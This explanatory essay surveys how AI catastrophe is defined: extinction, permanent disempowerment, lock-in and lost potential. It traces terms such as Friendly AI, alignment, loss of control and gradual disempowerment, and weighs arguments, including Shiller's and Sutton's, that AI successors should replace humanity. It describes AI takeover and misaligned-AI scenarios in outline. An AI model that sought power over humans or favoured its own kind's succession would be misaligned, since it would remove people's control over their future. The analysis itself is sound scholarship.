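# Defining AI catastrophe: extinction, permanent disempowerment and curtailed potential

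## The outcomes at issue and how the words for them changed

An AI catastrophe is a very large disaster that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or makes possible. Since the early 2000s, a few philosophers and computer scientists have warned that machines able to out-think people could lead to one. Government ministers and heads of AI companies have joined them since 2023. Some of these people use the term to mean that every human dies. Others mean that people survive but no longer decide anything important, or that humanity ends up with a far poorer future than it could have had. Lawmakers who write rules for AI companies often mean something much smaller, such as an attack that kills dozens of people or does a billion dollars of damage.

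So two people can agree entirely on what AI will do to the world and still disagree on whether a catastrophe has taken place.

### Seven example futures

The following seven futures show where the definitions part. None of them is a forecast.

1. Every human dies, and machines that experience nothing spread in their place.
2. Humans willingly give way to AI descendants that have rich experiences of their own. In the end no humans remain.
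3. Humans live comfortably on Earth, while AI systems that took power by force hold everything else for good.
4. A small group of people uses obedient AI to rule for ever.
5. Humanity stays free and prosperous but settles for good on a future worth only a small part of the best one open to it.
6. AI systems in control run vast numbers of suffering digital minds, meaning minds that exist as computer programs. A few humans survive.
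7. A pandemic that someone created with the help of AI kills a billion people, and civilisation recovers.

Futures 1 and 2 both end with no surviving humans, though in one people die and in the other they hand over by choice. In futures 3 and 5, nobody need be hungry or afraid. Future 4 requires no fault in the AI, since the machines do what their owners tell them. Future 7 would kill about one in eight of the people now alive, but anyone who reserves the word "catastrophe" for losses without recovery has to exclude it.

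### Four basic ideas

**Misaligned AI** is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A system can be misaligned without malfunctioning or bearing anyone ill will. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an example that writers on the subject still use in various forms. People tell a superintelligence (a machine far smarter than any human) to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine follows the request literally, but its makers failed to give it the rest of what they cared about.

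An **AI takeover** happens when AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes. It is a route to an outcome rather than an outcome itself, and could lead to future 1, 3 or 6, depending on what the systems did with their power. Future 4 involves no AI takeover, because a few people stay in charge of the machines.

**Expected value** is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 100 units and otherwise gets nothing, so the expected value is 50. If a government then makes an irreversible choice that cuts the chance to 5%, the expected value falls to 5 that day, although nobody has been hurt and the good future might still arrive. Some writers would date the catastrophe to the day of the choice. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a 2015 paper in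 which Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord discuss a definition of existential catastrophe along these lines.

**Lock-in** is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that can no longer be changed. Past tyrannies all needed people to farm, fight and keep records, and those people could grow old, rebel or starve. AI could remove that dependence. In 2002, Bostrom was already considering a world government that uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself against any uprising. Lock-in can also occur without tyranny. In future 5, people are free, and the only problem is that they have permanently settled for too little.

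### "Friendly AI" and "existential risk"

"Friendly AI", the oldest term still in use, described a successful outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, sent the first version of a long text on how to build a benevolent machine to a mailing list on 18 April 2001 (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formally released the text on 15 June. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

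The definition concerns behaviour and leaves open how a designer achieves it. It also sets no upper limit on the benefit. Yudkowsky wrote that success and failure could both have arbitrarily large consequences and that the future of humanity was at stake. One of his quick summaries of friendliness included an end to involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity. By that standard, survival alone falls far short of success, and a world like future 3 or 4 would be a failure.

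Yudkowsky acknowledged that "friendly" was hard to define, writing that twenty futurists asked what friendly behaviour is would give twenty answers. The word also suggested a machine with human feelings of friendship, a reading he took care to reject. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's emphasis moved during the 2000s from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI, a term that still described the danger only as the opposite of the goal.

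At about the same time, Bostrom named a class of dangers much wider than AI. *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note inviting comments on his paper, introduces "what I call 'existential risks'". The first version of the paper dates from 2001 and the published one from 2002. He wanted a new term because people learn to deal with danger by trial and error, and some disasters leave nobody able to learn from them. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and used the term for those that were both global and terminal. These included both the end of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

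From the start, then, "existential" meant more than "extinct". Bostrom divided the class into four groups:

- Bangs are sudden extinctions.
- In crunches, human life goes on but never develops into anything beyond its present form.
- Shrieks are futures in which a "posthuman" civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers are slow declines, in which such a civilisation gradually loses what people value.

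Badly programmed superintelligence appears twice in his lists, as a bang if it annihilates humankind and as a shriek if it takes over and puts its faulty goals into effect. The lists also include nearly all of Future 4, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, and the world afterwards reflects that group's peculiar values. Future 7 is instead among the disasters he classes as endurable.

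*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so demoted violence on a planetary scale to a lesser class. The objection is partly about tone, which Bostrom had tried to address. He wrote that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible, and that "endurable" did not mean acceptable. But he also called the world wars and the great plagues "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. Readers who do not share that standpoint have some reason to object. The chapter is wrong, however, to treat everything short of extinction as excluded, since Bostrom's crunches and shrieks both leave survivors.

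The same slip is common among people who like the term. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on such risks, found some writers using "existential risk" when they meant extinction alone, and others using it for disasters nowhere near grave enough to qualify. It advised them to say "extinction" when they mean extinction. The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* page likewise distinguishes the idea from human extinction and from a collapse from which civilisation can recover. The confusion also affects what the public hears. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* put that question to five experts and introduced it with a forecast of human extinction. Three answered no, but readers cannot tell from the tally alone whether those three were dismissing only future 1 or futures 3 and 4 as well.

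### "Control" and "alignment"

By 2014 researchers wanted a word for the technical task. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, used "the control problem" for the question of how people can keep a machine much cleverer than themselves from doing harm. Some researchers found the phrase adversarial because it seemed to imply that the machine would already be working against people, who would have to fight it for control. MIRI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, were also looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI".

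MIRI replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in drafts of its research agenda between 23 October and 20 November 2014. People close to the institute remember Russell proposing the word in conversation, and he wrote of "value alignment" in an essay that November. He has since told an audience that he did not coin the name of the problem, so it remains unclear who did. In the agenda it released in December 2014, MIRI called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals.

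That was close to the old meaning of Friendly AI, but this usage did not last. In July 2016, another MIRI agenda used "aligned" as shorthand for alignment with the interests of the *operators*. The researcher Paul Christiano, who had preferred "AI control", adopted "alignment" too, but in the narrower sense of an AI trying to do what its user wants. Others kept using the word for the whole project of making the arrival of powerful AI go well.

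Whether future 4 counts as misaligned depends on the definition. The rulers' machines are badly misaligned if alignment means that AI serves humanity, but perfectly aligned if it means that AI does what its operators want, even though the world they produce is terrible. An acquaintance who had talked with Yudkowsky reported his objection to the second, narrower sense as roughly that young researchers would conclude that serious people make AI useful to the powerful and leave the good of the world to the naive. The argument for the narrow sense was that a narrow problem is easier to study and that people who disagree about the ideal future can still work on it together.

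### The extinction statement of May 2023

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 brought the argument to a general audience. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Its signatories asked about propaganda, lost jobs, and non-human minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

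Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. In 22 words, it said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, head the list of signatories, and the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

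The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. They wrote that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might open up discussion and show everyone how many others shared the concern. "Extinction" suited this purpose because people could understand it without a theory of humanity's potential, and those who disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy could sign a statement about it. But read literally, the word covers only futures 1 and 2, and future 2 is surely not what most signatories had in mind. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, did mention "disempowerment", but he listed it with malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks, separate from the threat to human existence.

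Critics responded within days, on different grounds. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, took "extinction" literally and asked how AI would cause it. "Extinction is a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations," he wrote in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*. He went through the eight kinds of risk on the center's website and found that only the use of AI for weapons came close to causing extinction. Even there, the main example was chemical weapons, which treaties already ban. His request was reasonable, because the sentence was too short to include an argument and people who read nothing else could not judge the claim.

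Other critics were concerned less with the mechanism than with what received attention. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, called the list of signatories a "wall of shame", AIwire (2023) reported. Academics quoted in RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction* called the risk highly speculative compared with climate change and COVID-19, and said the real harm was the discrimination and entrenched advantage that AI was already making worse. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* objected most strongly to the wording itself. It conceded that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers to AI safety, but argued that extinction by that route is extremely unlikely and that researchers can reduce the danger by working on nearer problems, without making existential risk an explicit global priority.

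These objections are about whether extinction will happen and whether talking about it helps. They don't affect the definition, and someone could accept them all and still fear future 4.

### "P(doom)" and "catastrophic risk"

The slang term "P(doom)", mathematical shorthand for the probability of doom, became famous in the same months. It seems to come from a comment the programmer Tim Tyler left on the forum LessWrong in 2009. After GPT-4's release, journalists began asking well-known researchers for their estimates.

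The first complaint in *Stop talking about p(doom)* is that it is often unclear what the number refers to. It may be the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, or within two hundred, or only if somebody builds a superintelligence. Two published figures show the difficulty. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. Hinton, as The Conversation reports, has given a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades. Hinton's figure is lower, but he may well be the more worried of the two about AI, because his figure covers one cause, one outcome and one period, while Bostrom's covers every cause, several outcomes and no fixed period.

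Companies and legislators needed a term they could act on, and they chose "catastrophic risk". Anthropic used it in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI used it in its Preparedness Framework that December. Both documents tie safety measures to what a company's models can do. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Companies and legislators probably chose the term because a company can test whether its model helps someone make a pathogen, and a court can count deaths, but neither can measure humanity's long-term potential.

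This vocabulary makes future 7 central to the subject instead of marginal, along with disasters ten million times smaller. Futures 3 and 5 become hard to describe, because they could happen without anyone being injured on any particular day. Convergence Analysis had objected to a similar blurring in another context, where writers used "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" interchangeably.

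### "Loss of control" and "gradual disempowerment"

Diplomats settled on a different phrase, "loss of control". The pause letter of March 2023 had asked whether to "risk loss of control of our civilisation". That November, the British government gathered ministers, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, where one round table discussed loss of control over frontier AI. The summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts chaired by Bengio writes for governments. Its January 2025 and February 2026 editions both treat loss of control as a separate risk.

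For officials, the phrase has advantages over "extinction" because it describes a condition of the machines and does not commit anyone to a death toll. But it leaves open whether people can get control back, which is the point that matters most to Bostrom's definition. It could describe both a runaway program that engineers shut down after an afternoon and the permanent rule of future 3. Cristianini complained that none of the pause letter's questions described a specific path to extinction, and the same complaint applies to this phrase. A defender could reply that a civilisation can lose control of its future without dying out.

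*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argued that humans might lose control to AI without the distinct moment of loss that the phrase "loss of control" suggests. The paper introduced its term as a contrast with abrupt takeover. In the scenario it describes, AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and humans permanently lose influence even though no AI planned to take it. Existing terms assumed a malicious actor or at least an accident, and the new term was meant to name a failure that could occur without either. The paper also extended "alignment" to whole societal systems, using it to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. Every individual AI could therefore be aligned with its designers' intentions while the economy as a whole was misaligned.

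The outcome now in focus is future 3 without the violence. People might be rich in absolute terms and still have no say. Kulveit and colleagues call this permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe in itself, and add that it could plausibly end in extinction. The 2023 press release, by contrast, listed disempowerment alongside misinformation.

Writers have since mixed the older and newer terms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, classes the slow route as "gradual loss of control" and also traces a path on which displaced workers can no longer afford to live, so a phrase about influence comes to cover destitution as well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in the slow scenarios and their shared assumption that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. If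 societies in turmoil slowed the technology down, the loss of power might stop before it became permanent.

The open letters of 2025 no longer described the danger in one word. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September, named engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and warned that meaningful human control would become harder to exert. In October, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and disempowerment, through losses of freedom and control, to human extinction. Because a person could sign the statement out of fear of future 1, 3 or 4, a signature does not show which of these the signer fears.

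## Human extinction, and whether replacement by successors counts

The simplest definition of an AI catastrophe is human extinction, which the EA Forum's *Human extinction* page defines as the destruction of all members of the species *Homo sapiens*. On this definition, the catastrophe would be complete when the last human died.

### Why many people stop at extinction

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, literally every person on Earth will die. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares regard loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI. For them, the catastrophe is the deaths that this loss of control leads to.

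A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven. It names three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Like the objections of 2023, these questions cast doubt on whether the event will occur but do not dispute its definition.

The definition also reflects a widely shared view. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, describes a "consensus view" that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Accepting this doesn't require a theory about the value of the far future, and even most people who want humanity to disappear accept it. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that being born is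 always a harm, distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and approves only of the second, in which people stop having children. The exceptions are fringe groups such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which urged its readers to wipe out humanity with designer pathogens.

People agree, though, only that killing everyone would be bad. Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses honest arguments, without coercion, to persuade everyone in the world not to have children. About 120 years later the last human dies. The species is extinct by the plain definition, though the superintelligence has killed nobody. Some philosophers see nothing bad in this ending, while others side with Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". They disagree about whether the absence of future people is a loss, a question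 the plain definition was meant to avoid.

### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves tries to improve the definition. She starts with the simplest version, that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species, and then looks for cases that this version gets wrong.

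Greaves first considers the end of the universe. Physics will eventually make life impossible everywhere, so humanity is bound to go extinct. If people lasted until then, their extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. She therefore adds the word "premature", so that only early extinction counts.

Next she asks why the species should matter. Humans might evolve so far that biologists would classify their descendants as a different species, and this alone would be no cause for concern. Genetically enhanced people, AI or a mutated animal competitor might also replace *Homo sapiens*. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, none of these replacements has to be a catastrophe if the newcomers have the two traits that made humans special. One is sentience, since humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals. The other is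 intelligence, which has let humans raise their numbers and living standards, and gives only them a realistic prospect of settling beyond Earth. She therefore replaces "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth".

The reference to Earth also causes a problem. If the planet became uninhabitable while people flourished elsewhere, nothing of moral importance would have ended, because location doesn't matter morally in itself. But if Greaves simply deleted the reference, the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would mean that intelligent life had not gone extinct, even if everything descended from life on Earth had perished. She therefore refers to where life originated instead of where it lives, and her final definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

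Each change is reasonable, but together they remove much of the appeal of extinction as a definition. "Premature" requires some idea of how long humanity ought to have lasted, and Greaves gives no cut-off. "Sentient" requires a way to tell which machines feel anything. Choosing sentience and intelligence as the traits that matter also depends on a view about what is valuable.

Greaves also describes a case in which AI without any experiences takes over, humans die out, and the AI then creates large numbers of beings with very good lives. She says that this need not be an existential catastrophe. But her definition would count it as one if those beings were happy but not especially clever, because no life that was both intelligent and sentient would remain. She fundamentally wants many beings with good lives to exist throughout the long future, and intelligent, sentient successors are only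 one way to achieve that.

She concludes that any definition based on extinction is too narrow because it leaves out outcomes such as permanent worldwide tyranny (future 4), and she moves on to definitions based on lost value.

### What has to disappear

Torres approaches the same problem by giving the different kinds of extinction separate names, of which there are at least six. Demographic extinction means that the population falls to zero, and phyletic extinction that the species evolves into another one. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, an opinion piece written in response to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, defines three more:

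- Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, whatever comes afterwards.
- Final extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* without any successors.
- Normative extinction occurs when humans do have successors, but these lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

A successor here is anything that comes after humanity, including whatever killed it. An AI that exterminated everyone to make paperclips would cause terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would still exist. Torres calls this a technological case of parricide. Because the AI's only goal would be making paperclips, people who want better successors would call this normative extinction.

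A definition can also go wrong in the other direction, by counting humanity as alive when most people would say it was over. In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, describes a disaster that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but never rebuild the population. In another of her cases, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language. In a third, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three, but she concludes that humanity does not, because by "humanity" she means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

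This gives at least six accounts of what would have to disappear. Applied to futures 1 and 2, they yield the following verdicts.

| Definition | Future 1: all humans die, unfeeling machines spread | Future 2: humans give way to AI descendants with rich experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal extinction (Torres) | Extinction | Extinction |
| Final extinction (Torres) | Not extinction | Not extinction |
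| Normative extinction (Torres), with consciousness required | Extinction | Not extinction |
| Premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life (Greaves) | Extinction | Not extinction |
| End of "Earth-originating intelligent life" (Bostrom) | Not extinction | Not extinction |
| End of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Extinction | Extinction |

Bostrom's entry is surprising because in 2013 he defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Torres points out that a superintelligence that killed everyone would meet that definition, so, taken literally, "humanity" would still exist. Bostrom's word "extinction" therefore leaves out the event that Yudkowsky and Soares are warning about. This doesn't commit him to thinking the event acceptable, because future 1 still falls under the other half of his definition of existential risk, the drastic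 loss of potential.

Two people who say they oppose human extinction may want opposite things. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) gives the example of one person who wants to preserve the species and another who would gladly see a superior one replace it.

The 2023 opinion piece goes further, claiming that an influential group in technology, including several of the best-known writers on existential risk, does not ultimately care whether *Homo sapiens* survives. Torres quotes Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, as writing that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might squander most of its potential. Bostrom has said that a transformation into another species might be very desirable, depending on the result. These passages show that both writers would welcome some futures without *Homo sapiens*, but not that they are indifferent to how people get there.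 Someone can consistently think that species membership has no moral importance and that killing everyone alive would be an atrocity. In the later, more careful paper, Torres grants that people with a broad definition of humanity may still call the violent replacement of *Homo sapiens* a horrible catastrophe, though one closer to genocide than to the end of humanity.

### The case for replacement

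Some people want artificial successors to replace humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw a world in which humanity's "artificial progeny" had usurped it, and Torres quotes his cheerful prediction that humanity "is in its last century". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly regards digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of machines through reward), has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that succession to AI is inevitable. He reasons that no single authority can speak for humanity and stop the research, that researchers will in time understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will then tend to gain resources and power. He thinks people should prepare for this and can choose to see the machines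 as offspring and take pride in them. But his argument is mainly a forecast, and people don't have reason to welcome something just because it will happen.

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes two assumptions about technology in his moral argument, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. The first is that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love. The second is that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and bodies that decay with age.

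Shiller then derives a moral principle from one that most people already hold, that it is wrong to gain a little for ourselves when future generations would lose far more. His example is continuing to heat the planet for profit. Such choices also affect who is born. The people who suffer from a hotter climate would not have existed if their ancestors had chosen otherwise, so they cannot complain that the choice made them worse off. Shiller argues that if the choice is still wrong, it must be because it brings about a worse-off population when a better-off one was possible. He sees no good reason to forbid this while treating great improvements as optional. He concludes that we should also benefit future generations greatly when we would give up comparatively little, even if doing so changes who they are.

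Shiller argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible, and that the land, energy and materials they use could support artificial beings with better ones. Once such beings are possible, he writes, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for them. He rules out force and suicide, and he would not stop anyone from having a human child. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, or people could raise artificial children in place of biological ones, and the final humans would have those children for company. He calls replacement the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether it is an obligation.

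He answers the objection that imperfection gives life its depth by saying that designers could include as much imperfection as was good for their creations, and that evolution is unlikely to have hit on the right amount by luck. He also argues that improving humans would probably be harder than starting afresh, and that humans would still need food and space. If diversity matters, artificial beings could be more varied than people are. He adds that keeping a token number of humans in small communities would be in the spirit of his proposal. This is a significant concession, because humans would then not be extinct, and his argument would be about who gets most of the resources.

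The moral step in Shiller's argument is the weakest. A person can believe that we must not leave future people in misery without believing that we must create the happiest population available. Many people think a decent life is enough, and a human future could provide that. Shiller's symmetry between avoiding harm and conferring benefits holds only for someone who already compares whole populations by how well off they are.

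Almost no one in this camp would accept just any successor. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, has popularised the phrase "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future in their place. His main conditions are that it be conscious and that it keep developing new powers. In a paper that Torres quotes, Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill use "human" to include descendants "with at least comparable moral status". Ord extends "humanity" to new kinds of moral agents, meaning beings that can respond to moral reasons.

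A machine could meet one of these conditions without the other. It might reason flawlessly about right and wrong but feel nothing, or have intense experiences but no moral sense. Future 1 fails any test that requires consciousness. Future 2 meets that requirement by stipulation, but its description leaves open whether the AI descendants are good.

### Consent, attachment and doubt about machine experience

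The objection from consent is that nobody may decide on behalf of everyone else that humanity should end. Shiller accepts that this rules out force, and future 2 describes humans who give way willingly. But a whole species has no obvious way to consent. Torres notes that low birth rates could cause extinction if fertility stayed below the replacement level, even if some people kept having children. Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself range from 150 to 40,000 people. A minority that badly wanted a human future could lose it through the private choices of others, none of whom had agreed to extinction. If the successors themselves do the persuading and can out-argue any human, it will also be difficult to tell free agreement from manipulation.

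Even so, consent cannot settle whether replacement is bad. Lack of consent is an objection to certain ways of bringing replacement about, and if every living person freely agreed, that objection would no longer apply to future 2.

The objection from attachment would hold even if everyone agreed on everything else. Finneron-Burns considers machines, or human minds copied into machines, that do science, make art, feel emotions and live longer and more easily than people do. If humanity were only a set of capacities, it would continue in them. She thinks many people would resist this conclusion, and that anyone who does needs to explain why human bodies matter. Her own explanation draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams. She argues that even if it makes no difference to the cosmos which species thinks and creates, it can matter *to us* that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

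Shiller replies that attachment to one's own kind also lies behind prejudice in favour of one's own sex or race, and that a fair judge would try to set it aside. The comparison has some force, but it does not establish his conclusion. Racial prejudice is wrong largely because it leads people to mistreat others who exist, whereas a preference for having human grandchildren mistreats no one, since the artificial beings who might have lived instead never come into existence. Finneron-Burns, however, rests too much on attachment. On her account, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct and leave no successors. The comparison then gives no weight to the rich experiences of everyone in future 2, which is hard to accept even for a reader who would be sorry to see humans go.

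Machine successors might have no experiences at all. Torres imagines two worlds that look exactly alike, except that in one of them nobody feels anything. Many advocates of artificial successors would say that this world is worthless. Shiller assumes that conscious machines are possible and argues for it only briefly. He says that engineers are reproducing the functions of neurons with growing success. If they eventually build something that behaves as we do because of similar internal processes, he thinks we should infer that it has similar experiences, as we do with animals. He concedes that it is "very reasonable" to hold that we could never know.

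That concession matters more than Shiller allows. A machine civilisation full of joy and one with no inner life might look the same to an outside observer, so people could hand over the world believing they were choosing future 2 and get the empty world of future 1, though without the violence. Nobody would remain to discover the mistake. By his own reckoning, waiting would sacrifice little, because a delay of some centuries to study consciousness would take away only a small part of a utopia that could last indefinitely. Even a convinced supporter of replacement therefore has a strong reason to delay it while this doubt remains, though not to reject it for ever.

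### What would change minds

Shiller acknowledges that his argument could fail if a sceptic showed that artificial minds are impossible or undetectable, identified something of value in humans that machines cannot have, or defended the view that we owe future generations very little. He also allows that readers may take the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable would look much weaker if governments managed to hold back the most advanced AI for several decades.

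A well-supported theory of consciousness that settled whether machines have experiences might turn some opponents of replacement into supporters. It would not sway those who object out of attachment, because Finneron-Burns already supposes that the machines think and feel. But feelings of kinship can change. A mind copied from someone's mother might seem like family in a way that a factory-built system never would, and people who grew up with artificial siblings might have a broader idea of "our own kind".

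## Existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential

A definition based on extinction leaves out futures 3 to 6, and it can also put the catastrophe at the wrong date. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano erupts, and its ash stops farming for decades and kills everyone. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) argue that the eruption was bad but that the worst damage came much earlier, because once nobody could escape the regime, some disaster was eventually going to wipe out humanity. They want a definition that dates the catastrophe to the takeover.

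The usual way to get one is to define the catastrophe by what becomes of humanity's long-run future, whether or not anyone survives.

### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom's 2002 definition already covered lost potential as well as extinction. Most people now cite the wording in his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Bostrom calls it an existential success if humanity dies out only at the end of the universe, after achieving much of its potential.

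He also replaced his bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four new classes. These are defined in relation to "technological maturity", meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible.

- In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering.
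- In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can later put right.
- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them for good.

Future 1 is a flawed realisation. Bostrom's example of a flawed realisation is a world in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving a wealthy and capable civilisation with no conscious inhabitants. Future 5 is also a flawed realisation, because its people have mature technology but use it badly. Future 4 is a flawed realisation if the rulers develop technology fully and a stagnation if they hold it back. Future 2 need not be a catastrophe. Future 3 is harder to classify. Bostrom's broad sense of "humanity" can include the AI systems that took power, so the classification depends largely on what those systems do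 with the resources they control. Future 7 is not a catastrophe in this sense because civilisation recovers.

### Why these outcomes belong together

The case for grouping such different outcomes begins with a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the war that kills everyone would end a human history that could continue for another billion years.

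Bostrom estimates that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length, or more than a million for each person now alive. His estimates are far larger when he includes other planets and minds that run on computers. By this reckoning, the deaths of everyone alive are only a tiny part of the loss from extinction. An outcome that spares all those people but loses the same future would then be nearly as bad, and a definition that separates the two would rest on a relatively minor difference.

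The argument assumes that a future life counts as much as a present one, even if that person will exist only if we act in a certain way. Bostrom states this assumption explicitly and adds that other outlooks also support avoiding such outcomes, including the idea that humanity's future is a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Those outlooks support his concern in general, but they don't obviously imply that a lasting dictatorship is about as bad as everyone's death.

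### Ord's shorter version

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition covers extinction because extinction destroys that potential. He describes the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and sorts the bad sets into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form.

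Ord deliberately leaves vague how much of humanity's potential must be lost, though he requires that very little remain. Convergence Analysis would prefer his definition to say "the vast majority" of the potential, because "destruction" might suggest that all of it must be lost. It classes smaller permanent losses separately as "non-existential trajectory changes", which can still matter a great deal.

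An existential catastrophe, as Ord defines it, can happen without a visible disaster. He writes that if humanity could do far better than it does now, anything that fixed the present state of the world for ever would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child may not suffer at the time, but the choice can rule out most of what the child's life could have been. Ord also dates a slow catastrophe to the point of no return, which could come long before the worst effects.

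### A small chance of escape

Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change their first example so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. They find that Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly settle whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe. If it isn't, the term leaves out the kind of event that people should strive to avoid. But if it is and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was temporary.

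They conclude that potential "isn't binary" and propose a definition that allows for degrees, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, because it makes a good future very unlikely. If the last hope of escape disappears a century later, that is a second existential catastrophe, because it removes most of the remaining expected value.

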